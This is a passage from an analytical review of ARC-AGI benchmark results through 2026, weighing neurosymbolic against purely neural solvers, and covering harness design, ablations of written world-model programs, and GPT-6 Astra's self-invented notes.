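A small experiment by V. Dyachenko, summarised by Favole and colleagues, is more relevant to the neurosymbolic argument. A language model wrote programs in a small domain-specific language for 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and solved two of them outright. A genetic search then started from those programs and solved four more without further calls to the model. The symbolic search improved the network's own attempts, as the argument predicts, but six solved puzzles are too few to support a firm conclusion.

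Case and Danger offer AlexNot as proof that symbolic reasoning can contribute something, using very few resources and in a form that people can read. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Solvers that are neural throughout

Two NVIDIA researchers built NVARC by fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion weights. Case and Danger call it purely neural, while Das and colleagues class it as a hybrid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. Researchers commonly produce such examples by writing programs that generate the grids. The disagreement is understandable because a network trained on them contains no DSL at test time but has learned from the output of symbolic code.

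Mithil Vakde's solver is a cleaner case because it used no text pretraining and no domain-specific language (DSL). In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data were the public training puzzles and the worked pairs of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network also learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which it combined with the grids.

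That design is awkward for Chollet's theory because it distinguishes one puzzle's rule from another's only by a point in a continuous space, the sort of representation he considers unsuited to exact rules. Yet the solver did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as Greenblatt's 2,048 programs, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. However, it has to train on a puzzle's examples before it can answer, and it scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

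Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches and found that program synthesis, neurosymbolic and neural systems all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. If symbolic components fixed a weakness in combining rules, hybrids' scores should have fallen less than neural solvers' on ARC-AGI-2's multi-rule puzzles, but the survey found no such advantage.

The survey's figures go up to February 2026, and its best systems did not fit the pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from 96% to 84.6%, while Vakde's network fell to about a sixth of its earlier score and FairlySymbolic to about an eleventh. Judging by these cases, a system's size and cost predicted the drop better than whether it used symbols. That fits Sutton's argument about computing power better than Marcus's, unless the large models were using symbolic tools.

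Small networks have kept improving too. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest. That is higher than AlexNot and NVARC scored together.

### The grand prize of December 2026

The contest's target was 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 grand prize would go to the top score even if it was below the target, because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, passed the target with the top score of 91.25%.

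Contest entries have to run offline, so Chen's system could not send the puzzles to a commercial model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Favole and colleagues give the computing limit as 12 hours on four graphics processors. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" (methods such as the MIT group's test-time training), but does not say which of these Chen used. EconoTimes gives the score but does not describe the method.

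Neither side can yet take credit for the contest's most impressive result. The winning code is open source, so other researchers can remove components one at a time and measure how much the score drops.

### Whether models grasp the intended concept

A solver can also reach the right grid for the wrong reason, for example by following a colour that happens to mark the correct object in every worked pair. To make this harder, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC, an earlier collection that groups ARC-style puzzles under 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three, so a shortcut has more chances to fail.

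Of the eight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.48% of the test grids right. But every model got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen did well on "center" (83%) and badly on "order" (40%) and "count" (33%), which require comparing objects.

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 63% of the time would get ten out of ten on only about 1% of puzzles. The models probably apply the correct rule reliably in some puzzles and use something that works only part of the time in others. Either shortcuts or mistakes in writing out a large grid would produce this pattern, and we can't tell which from the scores.

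Mondorf and colleagues therefore also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These formed clusters, but mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, rather than by the intended concept. Two puzzles that involved moving objects were often close together even if only one was about containment. The intended concepts were recognisable, since an independent annotator picked the right one for 96.75% of the puzzles.

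This is mixed evidence for the models. The same operation clustered together across very different puzzles, so the models had not simply memorised surface patterns. It is also a first step towards Marcus's 2020 proposal to look for variables, and operations over them, inside a successful network. The clusters show that the models tell operations apart, but not that they apply an operation to a variable, which is the part Marcus cares about most. All eight models are also open-weight systems, well behind the best commercial ones.

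### What a solver's score says about its architecture

Favole and colleagues report that their solver, FairlySymbolic, at first solved 36.9% of ConceptARC's test grids. They examined its failures, added operations for the missing concepts, and raised the score to 99.4%. Some of the improvement carried over to ARC-AGI-1, where the number of public evaluation puzzles solved rose from 73 to 110, but the number solved on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set stayed at 3. The architecture changed little, and most of the gain on ConceptARC came from what the designers had learned about that benchmark.

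A comparison that Marcus cites from outside ARC has the same weakness. Researchers at Tufts University tested a hybrid system against a neural one on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time without placing a larger piece on a smaller one. The hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the neural system 34%, though Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built. The result shows that the right symbols help a great deal when designers already know the rules of a task, but not that a system could find those symbols itself. ARC puzzles test whether a system can find the rule.

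Neural solvers also benefit from preparation. Training on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles gives a network knowledge of what ARC puzzles tend to look like, roughly as 22 hand-written patterns do for a hybrid. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts both kinds of preparation against a score, while a raw percentage ignores them.

A solver's score can refute a claim that something is impossible. Vakde's 44% shows that a network can solve a substantial share of ARC-AGI-1 without a DSL, and AlexNot shows that a purely symbolic system can make some progress on ARC-AGI-2. To show that one architecture is better in general, researchers would have to add or remove a single component at the same measured cost, and then test the system, without further changes, on a task that nobody had prepared it for.

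Das and colleagues came closest when they tried their method on KiVA, a set of visual analogies that uses pictures of everyday objects. The share of tasks that models got entirely right rose from 30.7% to 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 76.0% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even here, the researchers first had to write a new set of patterns for the system.

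## Symbolic tools and world models in later language models

In July 2025, Marcus argued that the leading AI companies had adopted his proposal without admitting it. His essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* is mainly about the code interpreter, a tool that runs code written by a language model and returns the result. OpenAI introduced one in 2023. In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had told a G7 audience that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that a code interpreter is a program that people put inside.

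### Code interpreters and the meaning of "neurosymbolic"

Marcus's favourite evidence is a chart from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The scores level off as computing power grows if the model has no tools, but are much higher if it does. He also cites work on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where language models failed at eight rings when researchers barred them from using code, and did much better when another group let them use it.

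These results show that a network performs better when it can hand exact procedures to a computer. But like the Tufts comparison, they involve a task with a well-known solution, so they reveal little about whether a system can find a rule on its own.

Chollet agrees with Marcus that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, and called this obvious in a post that the essay quotes. Marcus has made a similar claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which surrounds a language model with conventional software.

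Marcus also counts a system as neurosymbolic if it searches through several solutions, combines their results, or trains on data that symbolic rules have generated. He suspects that GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because its guardrails may have included symbolic filters. By this standard almost every commercial system is neurosymbolic, and the thesis becomes even harder to refute than under the "broad church" definition of Belle and Marcus. If GPT-4 had such filters and they are enough to make it a hybrid, Marcus also can't use its mistakes to show what pure networks lack.

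Marcus replies that he has called for hybrids all along and predicted their success. But he wants much closer integration than "a mere bolt-on", because the code still comes from a network that depends on similarity to its training examples. He expects that code to be buggy or altogether wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also wrote that AI still lacked proper ways to build symbolic world models on the fly. These are explicit descriptions, in rules or code, of how an environment works, which a system uses to predict and plan. ARC-AGI-3 tests both his prediction about code and his claim about world models.

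### How ARC-AGI-3 is played and scored

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-made games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few actions, but gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, and people need about 94 actions per level on average, according to the baseline figures in Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games hidden and describes the public ones as easier.

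The score compares an agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. For each level the agent completes, the scorer divides the human number by the agent's number and squares the result. If people need 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it earns a quarter of the credit. Harder levels carry more weight. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter momom2 objects that squaring punishes slow play for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human performance. An agent that finished every level with ten times the human number of actions would score 1%.

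When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest score by a frontier model was 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Records of later games point to a more basic problem than slow play, which could in principle also explain such a low score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often saw what an action had just done without turning it into a general rule. They also mistook games for ones they already knew, and finished levels without learning anything they could use on the next. These records support Marcus, who had for decades described the failure to get from a single observation to a rule as a weakness of deep learning.

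### Schema's written rules

A harness is the software around a model that sets what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. In the summer of 2026, Zeng and colleagues released Schema, a harness that makes a language model write down each game's rules as a program. It works in a loop:

1. The model turns the grid into objects with properties, such as a block and its position.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change them.
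3. It runs the program on the moves made so far and revises it wherever the prediction was wrong.
4. It tries out plans in the program, then plays a promising one in the real game.

Suppose pressing "right" moves a block from column 4 to column 7. The model might write a rule that adds 3 to the column. Later the block starts in column 2 and again stops in column 7, although the rule gives column 5. A better rule is that the block slides until something stops it. This rule covers both moves, and the model can use it to plan from any starting column.

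GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that July, scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The comparison isn't quite even, because when a game scored below 80, Schema reran it at Sol's maximum reasoning effort and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two attempts tends to raise scores by itself, but a second try at some of the games can't account for most of an 82-point gain.

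Memory explains more of the gain. The official harness made Sol discard its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the conversation grew long. The Decoder reported that this raised Sol's score to 38.3% without any instruction to write a simulator. Better memory alone could therefore provide roughly 25 of the 82 points.

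The designers' own insight may also inflate a score on public games. ARC Prize deliberately built as much human intelligence as it could into the "Human Intelligence Harness" on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The harness scored 95.3% in April, when models on their own still scored below 1%. Chollet made the same objection to an early harness, calling it "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" in a discussion of *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the company Symbolica. Schema's rules for each game come from the model, but its designers chose the loop and could study the games they tested it on.

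### Programs compared with text notes

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, tested whether the written program is what helps. He built four versions of one agent. The simplest kept its account of the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a runnable program of the rules. The third received regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules, and the fourth added a checker that replayed past moves and required an exact match. Each version played the 25 public games once at each setting.

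| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

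The checked program won every time, but its lead over plain text was only 2 to 13 points. Replacing GPT-5.4 at high effort with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort raised the text version by 38 points. For GPT-5.5, having to maintain a program without a checker actually lowered the score. And Sol at maximum effort, with only text notes, completed all 183 levels using 41% fewer actions than people. (The Sol runs used an updated agent, so only the two figures within each Sol row are directly comparable.)

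So a persistent program of the game isn't necessary, at least on the public set. Symbolic tools may still be necessary, because all four versions could write and run Python at any time. The comparison with OpenAI's experiment favours Marcus's position. Sol scored 38.3% when it could only remember its reasoning, and 96.0% in Rodionov's text version, where it also had files and Python. Access to code is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, though other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of it.

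Scores from other harnesses on the community leaderboard suggest the same conclusion as Rodionov's results. Several harnesses that build programs of the game score 99% or more, while Polyphony, which also writes verified Python files, scores 19.8%. The harnesses used different models, and the scores are self-reported. Strands Agents, which publishes an agent-building toolkit, cites research in which a harness that only kept a searchable log of past moves did about as well as Schema with far fewer tokens. Strands Agents is promoting its own product, but the finding again suggests that reliable access to the history matters as much as the form in which a model writes the rules.

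### GPT-6 Astra's scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on the semi-private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

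Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in July. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two models had used different harnesses. Her title overstates the case, though, because the model made a very large difference whichever harness is used. OpenAI estimated in its launch scorecard, as quoted by intenex on the forum Hacker News, that Sol would score about 30% with its reasoning preserved.

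| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The November scores with preserved reasoning are in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Mowshowitz gives the standard ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% in the same month, so Astra's result was not unique to one company's methods. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% of ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that gap, but a model that does well on static puzzles can still do badly on the games.

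Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves reasoning, even with its reasoning effort set to none. This is hard to explain, because that run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Perhaps most of the benefit came from keeping a fuller record of the game, which would fit the results from Sol.

### The notes Astra wrote

ARC Prize looked at how Astra kept track of the games and found that it had invented its own shorthand. A note from a game labelled s5i5, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, begins like this:

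```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…
```

According to ARC Prize, the note records the current level ("L8"), the orientation of a hub ("hub q2 (8↓)") and the lengths of the game's mechanisms. The entry "14=1" presumably means that the mechanism Astra labelled 14 has a length of 1. Astra also recorded which control performs each operation.

An invented rule shows how such a note is useful. If each press of a control lengthens mechanism 14 by 1, and the mechanism has to grow from length 1 to length 4, Astra can work out that it needs three presses before it makes any. The rule works for any starting length, and changing the record for mechanism 14 doesn't affect the records for other mechanisms. This is close to the operations over variables and separate records for individuals that Marcus has asked for since 2001.

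Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did something similar before Astra. When it scored 30.2% in July, The Decoder reported that it had translated games into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before. An equation for a reflection is the same sort of rule that solves the mirror puzzle, so a model that writes one has at least stated the rule in its general form.

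### Marcus's and Chollet's reactions

Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models, but he described his response as very tentative. He said nobody knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question. He also said that success on ARC does not prove that Astra is AGI, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was disappointed that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works.

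Marcus also named another test, a set of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had made a bet about at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them. These tasks would test robustness more directly than another ARC score would, because nobody designed them to fit a grid.

ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It says Astra efficiently builds causal models of a world, as the benchmark requires, but agrees with Marcus that this is not AGI. On the dispute about harnesses, Chollet told The Decoder in the summer that providers could use their own settings if they clearly reported them and their cost. intenex also quotes his forecast that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, or sooner if developers targeted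 it. Models did so in less than six months. This doesn't prove that developers targeted the benchmark, but it makes OpenAI's silence about its training data more of a problem.

### Whether the games require symbolic representations

Marcus's word "vindicating" covers two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that solving such tasks requires symbolic representations. The second is that engineers must build those representations in because a network won't learn them.

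The first claim has gained support. Schema's programs are symbolic by any definition, and Astra and Opus 5 produced variables and equations while doing well at games they had not seen. The models that succeeded by the autumn were writing down general rules, which the models that failed in the spring had trouble forming.

But ARC Prize observed the notes without testing their effect. An experimenter could change "14=1" to "14=2" and see whether Astra then presses the control twice instead of three times. If it did, the note would be part of how Astra plans. If it still pressed three times, its planning would depend on something other than the note. The scores are consistent with that possibility, since Astra reached 62.7% when it had to rely on its notes and 99.9% when it could keep more. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the preserved reasoning, so the extra material might be more of the same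 shorthand or something quite different.

This claim could also become as hard to refute as the one about code interpreters, because every language model works with words, and words are symbols in a loose sense. The claim is only interesting if it requires variables that take different values and rules that apply to all of them. Astra's shorthand appears to meet this stricter standard. A harder case for Marcus is an agent on the community leaderboard, Vision – Continual Learning v1, which carries learned weights from one game to the next. Its designer reported 63.1% on the public games in May, well above some harnesses that wrote programs. The leaderboard has too little detail about the agent to rule out that it uses symbols, but the agent is still a reason to treat the question as open.

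### Whether engineers have to build the symbols in

Schema offers some support for the second claim, since its designers decided that the model should write programs, test them and plan with them, and Sol's score rose greatly. The model still had to discover every rule itself. Marcus's warning that generated code tends to fail on unfamiliar problems did not hold for these games, although the loop helped by catching wrong rules and returning them for revision.

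Astra is much stronger evidence against the second claim. According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses carried notes or reasoning forward but did not make the model build a simulator. Marcus said in 2025 that AI had no proper way to build symbolic world models on the fly. Fourteen months later, Astra, a language model, was building them for unfamiliar games, using shorthand it had developed itself.

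Results from harness builders are consistent with this. With the newest models at full effort, Rodionov's elaborate checked program gained only two or three points over text. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs, one of three winners of ARC-AGI-3's first milestone prize, reported that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent. The team kept its harness simple and let the model choose how to represent each situation.

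Marcus can accept all this without contradicting himself, because in 2022 he doubted only that the deep learning systems of the time could learn to manipulate symbols. Astra suggests that deep learning systems now can, which is closer to what Browning and LeCun expected.

That conclusion assumes that Astra is the kind of system it appears to be. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's design for outsiders to tell whether it contains symbolic components. Nor has it disclosed enough about the training to tell whether Astra was trained on similar games or on examples of symbolic notes. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of small games together with programs that describe their rules, Astra would still have learned the symbols, but people would have supplied much of the abstraction through the training data. If the shorthand emerged from general training on text and code, the case for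 building symbols in would be much weaker.
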